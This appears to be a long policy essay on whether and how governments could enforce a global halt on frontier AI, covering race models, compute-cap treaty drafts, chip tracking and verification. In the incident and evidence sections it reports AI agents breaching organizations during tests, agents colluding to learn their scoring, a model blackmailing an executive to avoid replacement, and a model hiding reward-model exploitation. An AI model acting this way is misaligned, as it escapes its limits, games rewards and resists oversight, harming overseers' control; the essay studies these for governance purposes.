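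The models disagree about close races. When every team in Armstrong and colleagues' model knows how capable the others are, the leader cuts safety most if the second team is close behind. Stafford and colleagues find that a close race can be safer than one with a clear leader, if the states are very hostile and the one behind is capable enough to win by cutting corners. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) gives some support to their concern about the state that is behind. Participants chose the unsafe option more often when they were behind, and also responded to their opponent's earlier choices. The result suggests that a campaign for a halt shouldn't focus only on the leading country, though governments may not behave like people playing a simple game.

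In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model a moratorium between two states. They assume that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe and pausing carries none, and vary how bad a catastrophe would be. If it is bad enough, both states pause. If it is less bad, they may pause only if they trust each other, or both may race out of fear of losing. In the fourth case, the leader pauses and the laggard races to overtake it. Doubt about whether superintelligence is possible makes a pause more attractive, since a racing state may be trying to build something that can't be built.

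They vary how bad failure would be instead of how likely it is, but the two changes have similar effects. In the game above, an *a* of 85% would be low enough for a stable joint halt if a catastrophe counted as −234 instead of −100. Someone who takes extinction seriously could easily accept −234. Two of the paper's seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence, but readers can check the paper's assumptions.

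Katzke and Futerman, who see the race as a problem of trust, are the most hopeful. They assign 10 points to each state if both hold back and 1 to each if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. On these figures, a state should stop if it thinks its rival is more than 11% likely to stop. The two-state game gives the same threshold when *a* is about 29%, so their conclusion depends on governments being quite pessimistic about control or seeing enough other danger in a race, such as war.

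In their example, a more confident American government gives itself a 90% chance of controlling superintelligence and thinks that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build it. If the government regards Chinese dominance as no better than losing control, it will accept a 10% risk of losing control to avoid a 20% risk of China building superintelligence. It would hold back only if it thought its own chance of control was below 80%.

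In these models, harder alignment can make a halt easier to win, but only if governments can stop developing the technology, know how dangerous it is, and believe that their rivals know it too.

### What the connection is worth

A halt does more good in some scenarios than in others, so the value of a campaign for one depends on which scenarios it makes a halt more likely in. Suppose there is a 70% chance that alignment is hard, in which case the chance of success is 2% without a halt (*a*) and 40% with one (*b*). Suppose there is a 30% chance that it is easy, in which case *a* is 80% and *b* is 90%. A halt then adds 38 percentage points to the chance of success if alignment is hard, but only 10 if it is easy.

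Now compare three campaigns, each of which raises *h*, the chance of a halt, by an average of 1.05 percentage points.

| Where the campaign works | Rise in *h* there | Points added to the overall chance of success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Only in hard scenarios | 1.5 points | 0.40 |
| In all scenarios equally | 1.05 points | 0.31 |
| Only in easy scenarios | 3.5 points | 0.11 |

The first campaign is worth nearly four times as much as the last, even though the average chance of a halt is the same for both. An off switch might resemble the first. If governments built one and used it only after alarming evidence, it would mostly produce halts when alignment is hard, and would rarely delay an AI that was going to be safe. A campaign could resemble the last if hard alignment comes with sudden progress and hidden failures, because governments would then have time to negotiate mainly when they least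 needed a halt.

The need for a longer halt could reverse the ranking. If governments can sustain a halt for only a few years, and such a halt raises *b* in the hard scenarios to only 10% instead of 40%, the first campaign is worth 0.08 points, less than the last. The two campaigns are worth the same when *b* is 12%. So a pessimist can't assume that a halt won by frightening people is the most valuable kind.

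### The incidents of 2026 as warning shots

AI systems caused several public failures in 2026, which makes it possible to test part of this reasoning. In the most dramatic one, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, between July 11 and 13. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16. Four days later, OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out during a cybersecurity evaluation.

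On August 26, METR, an organization that tests AI systems, reported that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized board, although they were supposed to be isolated from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack, and they seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the evaluation would score them. Rendall and colleagues cite METR's investigation, along with reports from OpenAI and the UK's AI Security Institute, as evidence that AI systems knowingly break rules in pursuit of reward.

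Anthropic's test breaches became public on July 30. They dated back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), so the public learned of the earliest at least three months after it happened. In September, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had probed US government websites.

If visible failures lead to a halt, they should first change what people think and then what governments do. The change in opinion is hard to measure from the existing polls. Roussel and colleagues cite surveys in which 43% of respondents in 2023 were at least somewhat concerned that AI would cause human extinction, and about 60% supported a six-month pause. In 2025, 64% wanted superhuman AI delayed or banned. Most people therefore supported some kind of pause well before the incidents. The exit polls of November 2026 came after the incidents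 but asked different questions, so comparing them with the earlier surveys can't show what the incidents changed.

The companies' behavior changed more clearly. OpenAI announced the first of its training pauses on August 18, 33 days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack, so failure did lead to restraint in at least one company.

It worked much less well on governments. Rendall and colleagues cite a *New York Times* article of September 13 whose title described Washington as a place that "stirs, but mostly slumbers". The voluntary accord and the agreement with China on an incident channel followed later that month, but neither limits how capable AI may become. The incidents may have helped bring them about, but so may other events of the same months, such as the release of more capable models and calls for a slowdown from inside the industry.

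This is only a weak test of what a worse failure would do, since none of these incidents caused a catastrophe. They also seemed fixable with ordinary repairs, such as more careful tests and better training. A senator who doesn't already believe alignment is very hard can reasonably conclude that the companies need stricter security. A warning shot supports a halt only if people see it as evidence that repairs won't be enough, and the incidents of 2026 didn't force anyone to conclude that.

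These incidents also show how a warning could come too late. The public heard about the attack on Hugging Face within a week because the victim noticed it and said so. The Anthropic breaches took months to come out, although the models weren't trying to hide them. A system that was skilled at hiding its breaches could leave governments with much less time to react.

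## Technical work that would make a halt enforceable

To enforce a halt, governments would have to decide exactly what to forbid, find the computer chips needed to do it, and check whether anyone was cheating. Working out how to do much of this is technical governance research.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, by MIRI's technical governance team, lists about 400 research questions that need work. It groups them by four ways the world might respond to advanced AI and rates the dangers of each response.

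| Scenario | What happens | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lasting tyranny or other bad lock-in |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Off switch and halt | Countries build the capacity to stop AI development, then use it | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US national project | The US government races to build superintelligence first | High | Low | High | High |
| Light touch | Companies carry on with little government interference, roughly as now | High | High | Medium | Medium |
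| Threat of sabotage | Rival countries keep AI weak by threatening to wreck each other's projects | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

These are the team's own judgments, and the low ratings in the first row assume that the halt works.

Nobody has yet designed the off switch in any detail, and the team considers how to do so one of its most important questions. It also wants to know whether the US president could legally stop AI development tomorrow, which parts of an off switch would take years to build, and how many powerful models could become public before an off switch would no longer work. It thinks the hardest problem is getting decision makers to agree. Engineers can't solve that, but they can help develop a workable plan for decision makers to agree to.

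*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) rated how ready 35 possible measures were. Fifteen faced no technological obstacle, 12 needed significant effort, and eight lacked a working prototype. The ready measures mostly depend on people and rules, such as inspections, whistleblowers, spying and mandatory reports, while the least ready mostly depend on new hardware or software, such as chips that report their own location.

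### Defining what is forbidden

Governments would ideally forbid only dangerous AI systems, but nobody can reliably predict a system's abilities before it is trained. Proposals for a halt therefore usually limit the amount of computation used in training. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) was an early draft of such an agreement. Scher and colleagues published a much more detailed draft in November 2025. It measures computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic calculations an AI chip performs.

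| Activity | Rule in the draft |
| --- | --- |
| Training a new model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP | Forbidden |
| Further training of a model that predates the agreement, with more than 10²³ FLOP | Forbidden |
| Other training with more than 10²² FLOP | Needs approval from American and Chinese inspectors, and may use only approved methods |
| Training with less than 10²² FLOP | Allowed without approval |
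| Running a cluster more powerful than 16 H100s | Allowed only in a declared and monitored facility |

Sixteen H100s, which are AI chips made by NVIDIA, cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running efficiently, they would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. A hobbyist is therefore unlikely to break the rules by accident, and breaking the strictest one with 16 unmonitored chips would take a long time.

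The limits are strict by present standards. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, three times the maximum, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had exceeded that maximum. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how much computation is dangerous.

Limiting training also doesn't restrict the use of models people already have. In 2025, Scher and colleagues thought existing models weren't obviously capable enough to speed up AI research substantially. The automated researchers that Chen and colleagues built in 2026 make this harder to believe, because a system that can find training methods to reduce deception might also find methods to increase capability. A halt that began now would probably have to control how people use existing models too, which Scher and colleagues expect would require more invasive checks.

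### Why a computing limit weakens

Researchers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less computation. If the computation needed falls by a factor of three each year, then after five years a fixed limit on computation allows a model that would have needed 243 (3⁵) times the limit at the start. If it falls by a factor of six each year, the multiple is 7,776 (6⁵).

After five years at the slower of these rates, a legal training run of 10²⁴ FLOP would match one of about 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP today, 81 times what DeepSeek-V3 used. More worryingly, 16 unmonitored H100s could by then train in one week a model that would take 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP today, more than twice the strictest limit. To keep the rule as strict as it was at first, governments would have to lower the limit on unmonitored clusters from 16 H100s to about a fifteenth of one, which is less powerful than a high-end gaming graphics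 card. They would then have to monitor ordinary people's computers, which Scher and colleagues doubt is possible and think would be wrong.

The true rate is very uncertain. Scher and colleagues take the threefold figure from a 2024 study by Ho and others, which estimated that the computation needed halves about every eight months. The study's 95% confidence interval runs from 5 to 14 months, a range that makes an enormous difference over a long halt.

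| Yearly factor | Value of a fixed limit after 5 years | After 10 years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.2 (invented figure for progress under strict research limits) | 2.5 times | 6 times |
| 1.8 (halving every 14 months) | 20 times | 380 times |
| 3 (used by Scher and colleagues) | 243 times | 59,049 times |
| 5.3 (halving every 5 months) | 4,096 times | 17 million times |
| 6 | 7,776 times | 60 million times |

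The past rate of progress may also be a poor guide to the rate during a halt. Progress could slow if researchers run out of easy ideas or lack chips for experiments, or speed up if AI systems do more of the research. It can also come in jumps. Ho and colleagues estimated that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own, which is almost two years of ordinary progress. Governments could lower the limits each year to keep up with steady improvement, but a jump might come without warning.

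For this reason, the draft agreement restricts research as well as computation. It covers research into much better ways of training general-purpose AI, ways of training one model across many scattered clusters, and more efficient AI chips. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, could continue. If the restrictions held the yearly factor to 1.2, as in the first row of the table, the limit would weaken less in ten years than it would in two years at a factor of three.

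Barnett and his co-authors also describe a moratorium on making new AI chips, which they think might delay dangerous AI by decades even if research continued. Such a long delay is hard to believe if algorithms improve threefold each year, because after ten years existing chips would be about 59,000 times as effective. It is more plausible if researchers need a growing supply of chips to make progress.

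The research restrictions could also affect alignment research, since some of it makes AI more capable. The draft allows exceptions for safety evaluations and other work that officials consider safe, so alignment researchers might have to ask an international body which experiments they could run.

### Finding the chips

New chips are easier to track than existing ones, because so few companies can make them. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes about 90% of the most advanced logic chips, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the finest patterns on them. Inspectors could follow each chip from the factory to a registered data center. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) points out that if they did this well enough, governments would only have to search for hidden chips once, when the agreement began.

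That one search would be difficult. The draft gives countries 120 days to find every cluster above the 16-chip limit and either move it into a declared facility or declare the facility it is in. *How to Catch a GPU* reports that the research group Epoch AI, which relies on public sources, has identified the facilities that house only 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch has traced 15.7 million chips to the companies that own them, leaving 4.5 million without a known owner. Governments could find more using sales records, police powers and spies, but the public data they would start from is very incomplete.

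The table gives Scher and colleagues' guesses about how easy clusters are to find, along with the time each cluster would take to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. I scaled up the times from their figure for 16 chips.

| H100s in the cluster | Time to reach the strictest limit | How easy it is to find |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Easy, because of its size and power use |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Probably fairly easy |
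| 1,000 | 12 days | Unclear |
| 100 | 4 months | Possibly quite difficult |
| 16 | 2 years | No search needed, since the draft allows it |

The agreement is therefore most vulnerable to clusters of about a hundred to a few thousand chips. Someone could use one to break the strictest rule within months or days, and nobody knows whether inspectors would find it. A country could also link several of them and train one model across them all.

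Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024) recommends focusing on tracking chips because secret data centers may be hard to detect. Inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately. Later, they might be able to verify a chip's rough location by measuring how quickly it answers signals from servers around the world. But anyone who extracted a chip's secret key could have another device answer in its place. Barnett and his co-authors list this kind of location tracking among the measures that have no working prototype.

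### Checking what the chips run

The draft would let companies keep using most of their chips, for example to run existing chatbots. Inspectors would then have to distinguish permitted work from forbidden training without learning the companies' secrets.

One method is to audit chip time. The operator declares every job the chips have run, and inspectors rerun a sample of them on computers that both sides trust. They then check whether the time left over is enough for a forbidden training run. At the efficiency assumed above, reaching 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 280,000 hours of H100 time. A data center with 20,000 H100s has 14.4 million chip-hours in a month, so to enforce a limit this low, the audit must account for more than about 98% of them.

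Enforcing a halt also depends on methods that don't work well yet. According to *OVIG* (2026), a paper on checking AI training, the shortcuts that make large training runs efficient also make the runs hard to reproduce exactly. Cryptographic proofs of what a chip did still take too much computation for routine use on large models, and secure hardware can still be vulnerable to attack. Scher and Thiergart call the requirement for mutually trusted computers "a tall order".

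Limiting the connections between chips may be easier. Inspectors could divide a data center into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. The slow connections can carry text to and from users but not the much larger amounts of data that chips exchange when they train a model together. Scher and Thiergart think this would take only minor changes to existing technology, and inspectors wouldn't need to see the company's code. But a single group of 128 H100s could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about three months. Slow connections would therefore help prevent very large training runs, but they wouldn't be enough to enforce the draft's limit.

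The most detailed independent study is *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper led by researchers at RAND, an American policy institute. The team reviewed the literature, interviewed 18 experts, and proposed six layers of verification.

| Layer | How it works | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Features built into chips | Chips record what they do | Serious security problems, and owners may have to replace insecure chips |
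| Network taps | Devices copy the data passing between chips, to compare with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Analog sensors | Meters measure such things as power use, to check the declared work | Unsolved technical problems, and probably a need for separate trusted computers |
| Whistleblower programs | Staff report violations | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
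| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | People may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Countries spy on each other | Nobody knows how well it would work |

Baker and colleagues think each layer, if fully developed, could verify compliance by itself. If each independently missed half of all violations, all six together would miss only one in 64. But the layers may not be independent, since a carefully chosen and loyal staff might defeat whistleblower programs, interviews and spies together. Governments could start using those three layers soon, but Baker and colleagues expect that cheats could probably get around the other three until the technology improves substantially.

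They largely agree with MIRI's researchers about which methods are promising and how much work remains. But they studied the use of thousands of chips for several months, while MIRI's draft sets its limit at 16 chips. Their cautious optimism therefore suggests that countries could learn to monitor large data centers, but not enforce MIRI's whole agreement.

A related approach is to put a secure processor next to each AI chip, inside a case that reveals or prevents tampering. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), such a processor could record how much computation the chip did and on which data, and could help prove that the chip had not done something forbidden. Other proposals would stop a large training run from starting until every party had approved it with a cryptographic signature. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could probably design and test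 one version of the secure processor within two years and then add it to existing chips. A year later, Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress on checks built into chips, and thought the most relevant estimate was two to five more years.

Work on these methods continued in 2026. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* outlines a design for a gateway that would record a cluster's network traffic for later checking. In November, *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* examined using the electric current that chips draw to verify declared workloads. It cites recordings from NVIDIA chips, including some of training hidden inside what the operator had declared as ordinary service to users. Hidden training is the right kind of test, because Scher and Thiergart expected power measurements to be unreliable against a government that was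 trying to deceive inspectors.

### Finding secret projects

A country could sign an agreement to halt AI development and then continue in secret. To prevent this, Scher and colleagues rely largely on monitoring researchers and protecting whistleblowers. They estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical researchers and that only hundreds are critical to frontier development. Governments could interview these researchers, track where they work, and offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families.

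Whistleblowing works much better against large projects. Suppose each person on a secret project has an independent 1% chance of reporting it in a given year. The chance that at least one person reports it is 87% with 200 people, but only 18% with 20. Better algorithms would therefore make a secret project harder to detect in two ways, because it would need fewer chips and probably fewer people. Scher and colleagues accept that a few researchers with ordinary computers might escape notice if they were working on a completely different kind of AI.

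The draft also allows up to 20 inspections of suspicious sites a year in each country, with access within 24 hours. But each inspection needs the unanimous approval of an executive council whose first members are the United States and China, so as written, either could veto an inspection on its own territory. Other countries could treat a veto as evidence of guilt, but they would still not know what was at the site. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which Scher and colleagues used as a model, has a stronger rule that lets an inspection go ahead unless three quarters of its council vote to stop it.

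Researchers have started to study how a country might cheat on a halt. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) catalogs 28 ways to check that nobody is doing forbidden research, including some for detecting covert projects. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) examines whether a country could train frontier models on the seabed, and whether heat, sound or images would reveal the site.

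A halt doesn't need perfect detection if secret projects are slow. The AI Futures Project estimates that a small hidden project would take somewhat more than a decade, which is reassuring for a ten-year halt but not for a sixty-year one.

### Responding to a breach

If inspectors could no longer tell what a group of chips was doing, the draft would require the owner to turn the chips off. If a country refused to comply, the others would start with diplomacy and sanctions. If those failed, they could use other means to disrupt the project, which could risk war if the country were a nuclear power.

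Other governments might also have very little time to respond to a violation. Suppose a country expelled the inspectors from data centers containing a million H100s. If the chips worked together as efficiently as a small cluster, they could complete a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousand times the strictest limit, in about 12 days. A million chips would be harder to coordinate, so the run would probably take longer, but sanctions usually take much longer than a few weeks to change a government's policy.

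A country's breakout time is how long it would need to build a forbidden system once it started trying. Governments could lengthen it greatly by destroying existing AI chips and closing the factories that make them. Scher and colleagues estimate that a country that cheated might then need a decade or more to rebuild. But they would keep the chips and factories, because removing them would deprive people of valuable uses of AI and make the plan harder to win support for. They want the chips gathered in a few known places, where other countries could disable them more easily, and perhaps fitted with remote shutdown devices.

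This choice depends partly on how hard alignment is. Someone who gives a new superintelligence a 50% chance of being safe might accept a short breakout time to keep the benefits of existing AI, but someone who thinks a single superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone has a strong reason to want the chips destroyed, even though governments would be less likely to agree to that.

### Surveillance and abuse of power

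Even if all of this worked, it would give governments new powers over researchers and companies. Officials could decide which experiments were legal, question scientists, and shut down data centers.

Scher and colleagues reply that most people would notice little, since hardly anyone owns 16 H100s. Some precautions could also limit what inspectors learn. The draft would forbid them to take data out of a training facility, and Baker and colleagues recommend techniques that check a claim without exposing the models or data behind it. These are reasonable answers as long as the limit stays at 16 chips. If algorithms keep improving and governments lower the limit in response, the surveillance could reach ordinary computers.

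More privacy can also make cheating easier. Military and intelligence data centers are good places to hide a secret project, but the draft would allow less intrusive inspections there because no government is likely to let foreign inspectors move around them freely.

The larger worry is that someone could seize the off switch and use it to control other countries or political opponents. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. This would make abuse harder, but, as with the rule on inspections, a guilty party could block action by refusing its approval. Letting either superpower act alone would avoid this problem but make abuse easier.

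Scher and colleagues also argue that the risk of tyranny is greater without a halt than with one, since whoever controlled an aligned superintelligence might gain unrivaled power. This argument is strong for someone who expects alignment to succeed, but much weaker for a pessimist, who thinks the first superintelligence will probably obey nobody. The pessimist would do better to answer that extinction would be worse than tyranny, which is also the reply MIRI could give to Nora Belrose.

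## Research that tests whether a halt is needed and when it could end

Governments won't let foreign inspectors into their data centers without good evidence that AI development is too dangerous to continue. Once they have stopped it, they will need a way to tell when it is safe to start again. Alignment researchers can work on both problems, so someone who believes alignment is very hard can support a halt without leaving technical work.

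Showing that alignment is hard may also be much easier than solving it, just as an engineer can often show that a bridge will collapse without knowing how to build a stable one.

### Showing governments the danger

Sometimes evidence only needs to change a government's estimate slightly. In the two-state game described earlier, a government that lowers its estimate of *a* from 95% to 90% has reason to prefer a verified joint halt to a race. But both governments need convincing, so an experiment that American and Chinese researchers can each repeat is more useful than one on a secret model inside an American company.

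One kind of experiment puts a model in a tempting situation and records what it does. In the 2025 "agentic misalignment" experiment, which CeSIA's head describes to policymakers, Anthropic gave 16 models from several companies control of an email account at an invented firm. In the best-known version, the emails showed that an executive was about to replace the model and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs.

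This result is easy to understand, but a skeptical official can reply that the researchers wrote a story that left the model few other options. In one variant, Anthropic told Claude Opus 4 to first consider whether it was being tested. The model used blackmail in 55% of the runs where it concluded the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those where it concluded it was a test. So the artificial setting may have made the model look safer than it was.

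In another kind of experiment, researchers deliberately train a fault into a model. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) recommends doing this with models too small to be dangerous, so that researchers can study deception or bad goals before they appear in stronger systems. Because the researchers know what the fault is, they can check whether others find it. In March 2025, Anthropic researchers reported training a model to exploit quirks in the system that scored its answers, for instance by adding chocolate to recipes where it didn't belong, and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams that hadn't been told about the fault then investigated the model. Three found it, but the fourth, which could talk to the model but couldn't examine its internals or training data, did not.

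The fourth team's failure is probably the more useful result for a government, because an inspector who can only talk to a model is in the same position. But these experiments can't show how often such faults arise by accident, and Anthropic ruled out this kind of research on models capable of serious harm.

Evidence also has to reach someone who is obliged to act on it. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Astra could detect about half the time that it was being tested. The testers told OpenAI they couldn't determine whether Astra was safe, and the company released it anyway.

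### Anthropic's plan for the worst case

In 2023, Anthropic described three scenarios. In the optimistic one, existing techniques are close to good enough. In the intermediate one, catastrophe is possible but a large research effort can prevent it. In the pessimistic one, people can't control a system that is broadly smarter than they are, so they must not build it.

Anthropic wrote that its role in the pessimistic scenario would be to provide as much evidence as possible that safety techniques can't prevent a catastrophe, and to "sound the alarm" so that the world's institutions could stop anyone from developing dangerous AI. In a slightly less hopeless scenario, it might instead support halting AI progress while everyone worked on safety, which is close to what MIRI wants.

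On this plan, alignment research is useful even if it fails. Anthropic separates research on making models behave better from "alignment science", which looks for weaknesses in the resulting methods. If alignment is nearly impossible, those weaknesses are the evidence for a halt. Anthropic also said that it should always act as if it might be in this pessimistic scenario until it had enough evidence to rule it out. It didn't specify how much failure would convince it that alignment was nearly impossible.

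Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports that three of Anthropic's researchers publicly raised an alarm about AI on the same night in September 2026. Coxon, who had just resigned, wrote that many executives and senior researchers try to sound sensible in the press but express fear in private. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct.

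Anthropic's official position is milder. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* describes a November 30 essay in which Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He wanted to keep authoritarian states from building AI first, expected great benefits from it, and believed people could build it safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

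Amodei asked for a slowdown, including laws to block the training or release of models above certain capability thresholds unless safety had improved to match. He also delayed the initial training of Anthropic's next model by at least six weeks. But after reviewing the company's internal data and interviewing its staff, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier.

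All of this is consistent with Anthropic believing that it is in the intermediate scenario. It is harder to see how Anthropic would find out if it was wrong. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi could find no explanation of why Amodei thinks Anthropic can build AI safely, or of why he expects to notice and stop if it can't. Anthropic itself warned in 2023 that the signs of a pessimistic scenario might be sudden and hard to spot, and a promise to stop once it concludes that it is in one is worth little if it may reach that conclusion too late.

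### Why a company makes a poor witness

Anthropic also has a lot to lose by deciding that alignment is impossible. It raised $81 billion when it went public on November 19, and few investors would want shares in a company that said nobody could build its future products safely.

Outsiders can't easily check Anthropic's judgment either. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a skeptical Tech Trenches blog post, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for the delayed training run, and that Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is good enough to start the run. Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in research on making later models more capable, but the promise exempts safety work, and Anthropic decides what counts as safety work.

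Other people would also be less likely to believe its warnings, because it has a stake in the answer. In October 2025, David Sacks, then in charge of White House AI policy, accused Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", meaning that Anthropic was frightening officials into passing rules that would benefit it. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, judged Clark and Amodei sincere.

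The reaction to Amodei's first call for a slowdown, in September 2026, was similar. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that some people read it as a marketing ploy before the stock market listing. The *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, called it an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance. Anthropic's shares then rose almost 16% on the day it announced the six-week delay. Index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise doesn't show that investors welcomed the delay, but cynics can easily use it to support their view.

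A halt needs the US and Chinese governments to agree, and both have reasons to distrust Anthropic, even if it is honest. Researchers who want their evidence to support a treaty should therefore get people without a financial interest to repeat the experiments. Amodei has called for outside evaluators with "employee-like access" to AI companies, which would help. But according to thezvi, the companies that promised such access haven't fully provided it, partly because they want to protect their intellectual property.

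### When a repair reassures people wrongly

If researchers demonstrate a dangerous fault and the company fixes it, officials may conclude that the system of testing and repair works and become less willing to support a halt. They would be right if alignment is moderately hard, but if it is very hard, the repair may have stopped the behavior the researchers saw without removing its cause.

Perfect behavior wouldn't show whether a halt is needed either. Anthropic expected that its most promising methods, if they worked, would produce models that appear aligned even in very hard tests. It acknowledged that this could mean the situation was either very good or among the worst possible. It thought telling these apart would be "merely very difficult" with interpretability and nearly impossible without it.

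Researchers can make a demonstration more informative by predicting what will happen after the repair. They might predict that a model trained not to blackmail anyone will find another way to avoid replacement in a situation it hasn't seen. If this is 80% likely when alignment is very hard and 20% likely when it is tractable, seeing it multiplies the odds that alignment is very hard by four. If the repair holds, those odds fall by a factor of four. But a successful repair on the original test might be 95% likely in one case and 90% in the other, so officials would learn almost nothing from it.

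Pessimists who make such predictions risk being publicly wrong, and that risk would give a government reason to believe them when their predictions came true.

### Recognizing that it is safe to resume

A halt eventually raises the question of when to end it. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* proposes keeping the halt in place until the AI field has "justified confidence" that progress could resume without catastrophic risk, which might take decades of dedicated research. It lists as a drawback that a halt is not a complete strategy.

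Regulators would struggle to tell when researchers had reached that point, because the system they would most need to test wouldn't exist yet. They would have to judge from theory and weaker systems, and weaker systems could be misleading if a sharp left turn is possible. Companies would also push for an early restart because they could make a fortune from it, while an official who feared being blamed for a disaster might never approve one.

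Testing alone can't provide much confidence that a model is safe. To show with 95% confidence that a model does something catastrophic less than once in 10,000 opportunities, it would have to pass about 30,000 realistic tests without a failure. Passing a test is weak evidence if the model recognizes that it is being tested, and Astra already recognizes about half of its tests. A superintelligence might recognize nearly all of them.

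Other industries deal with rare disasters by requiring a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes this as an organized argument, able to withstand criticism, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A safety case for training a new model might claim that the model can't escape its isolated computers, that monitors would catch an attempt, and that the model isn't inclined to do harm. The developer would have to support each claim with evidence, and a reviewer could challenge each one separately.

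The first two claims are about containment, and they become less reliable as the model grows more capable than those guarding it. A safety case for a superintelligence would depend almost entirely on the third claim, which researchers currently know least about how to support. Requiring a safety case therefore doesn't remove the need to solve alignment, but it does make a missing step in the argument harder to hide.

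### What OpenAI has proposed

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that companies should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Its first guidelines covered technical safeguards, operating practices and the investigation of misalignment incidents. OpenAI wanted these documents to become full safety cases eventually, but called that an "aspirational north star". It doubted that safety cases for AI could be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of AI capability brings unexpected complexity.

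OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that by November the company had introduced safety cases and required stronger evidence of aligned behavior throughout training. It still couldn't rely fully on alignment to prevent harm, so it trained models without live internet access and had its strongest models try to break out. The argument for safety therefore rests mostly on containment. The reviewers were OpenAI's own advisory group and a committee of its foundation's board, and foreign governments deciding whether to end a treaty would surely want someone outside OpenAI to judge.

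OpenAI's own pauses suggest that its standard is far from MIRI's. The company put its largest training run on hold for weeks. Before resuming it, OpenAI planned to run smaller training experiments and evaluations, test its safeguards and gather more evidence of alignment, according to EdexLive's *OpenAI pauses some frontier AI training as model capabilities accelerate*.

On November 30 OpenAI went further and proposed, in *People must remain in control of the future*, that developers agree on a series of capability thresholds and cross each one only after showing that their safeguards are sufficient. At the first threshold, they would have to show that people can still monitor the model reliably. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) traces the idea to an essay by the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, from eight days before the proposal.

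OpenAI suggests measuring capability with perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts the next piece of text, alongside other evaluations. Limits on computation allow more capable models as algorithms improve. A limit on perplexity could help because it would apply to the resulting model, however little computation it took. But reinforcement learning or better tools can make a model more capable without improving its predictions of ordinary text, so perplexity would be a poor measure by itself. It also measures only ability, so regulators could use it to decide when a safety case is due but not to judge whether the case is good.

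Unlike a halt, the proposal lets development continue until a company reaches a threshold and fails to meet the conditions. If alignment is very hard, strict, enforced conditions could have the same effect as a halt. OpenAI wrote that it would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control of the future. It also thought that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were far beyond their understanding. The permitted gap between AI and people could widen as safety methods and human abilities improved.

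### Better research or better researchers?

Soares and Yudkowsky would make increasing human abilities the main purpose of a halt and leave alignment to smarter successors. One method is whole-brain emulation, or uploading, which runs a detailed copy of a person's brain on a computer. Other methods would make biological brains work better.

Enhancement is attractive partly because it would be easier to regulate than AI. MIRI's strategy update says that enhancement is much less risky than AI and that its success is easier to recognize. A mathematics exam can show that a person has become much better at mathematics, whereas no exam can yet show that a superintelligence is aligned. But smarter researchers would still have to convince everyone else that their alignment solution worked, so enhancement only postpones the regulators' problem of verifying alignment.

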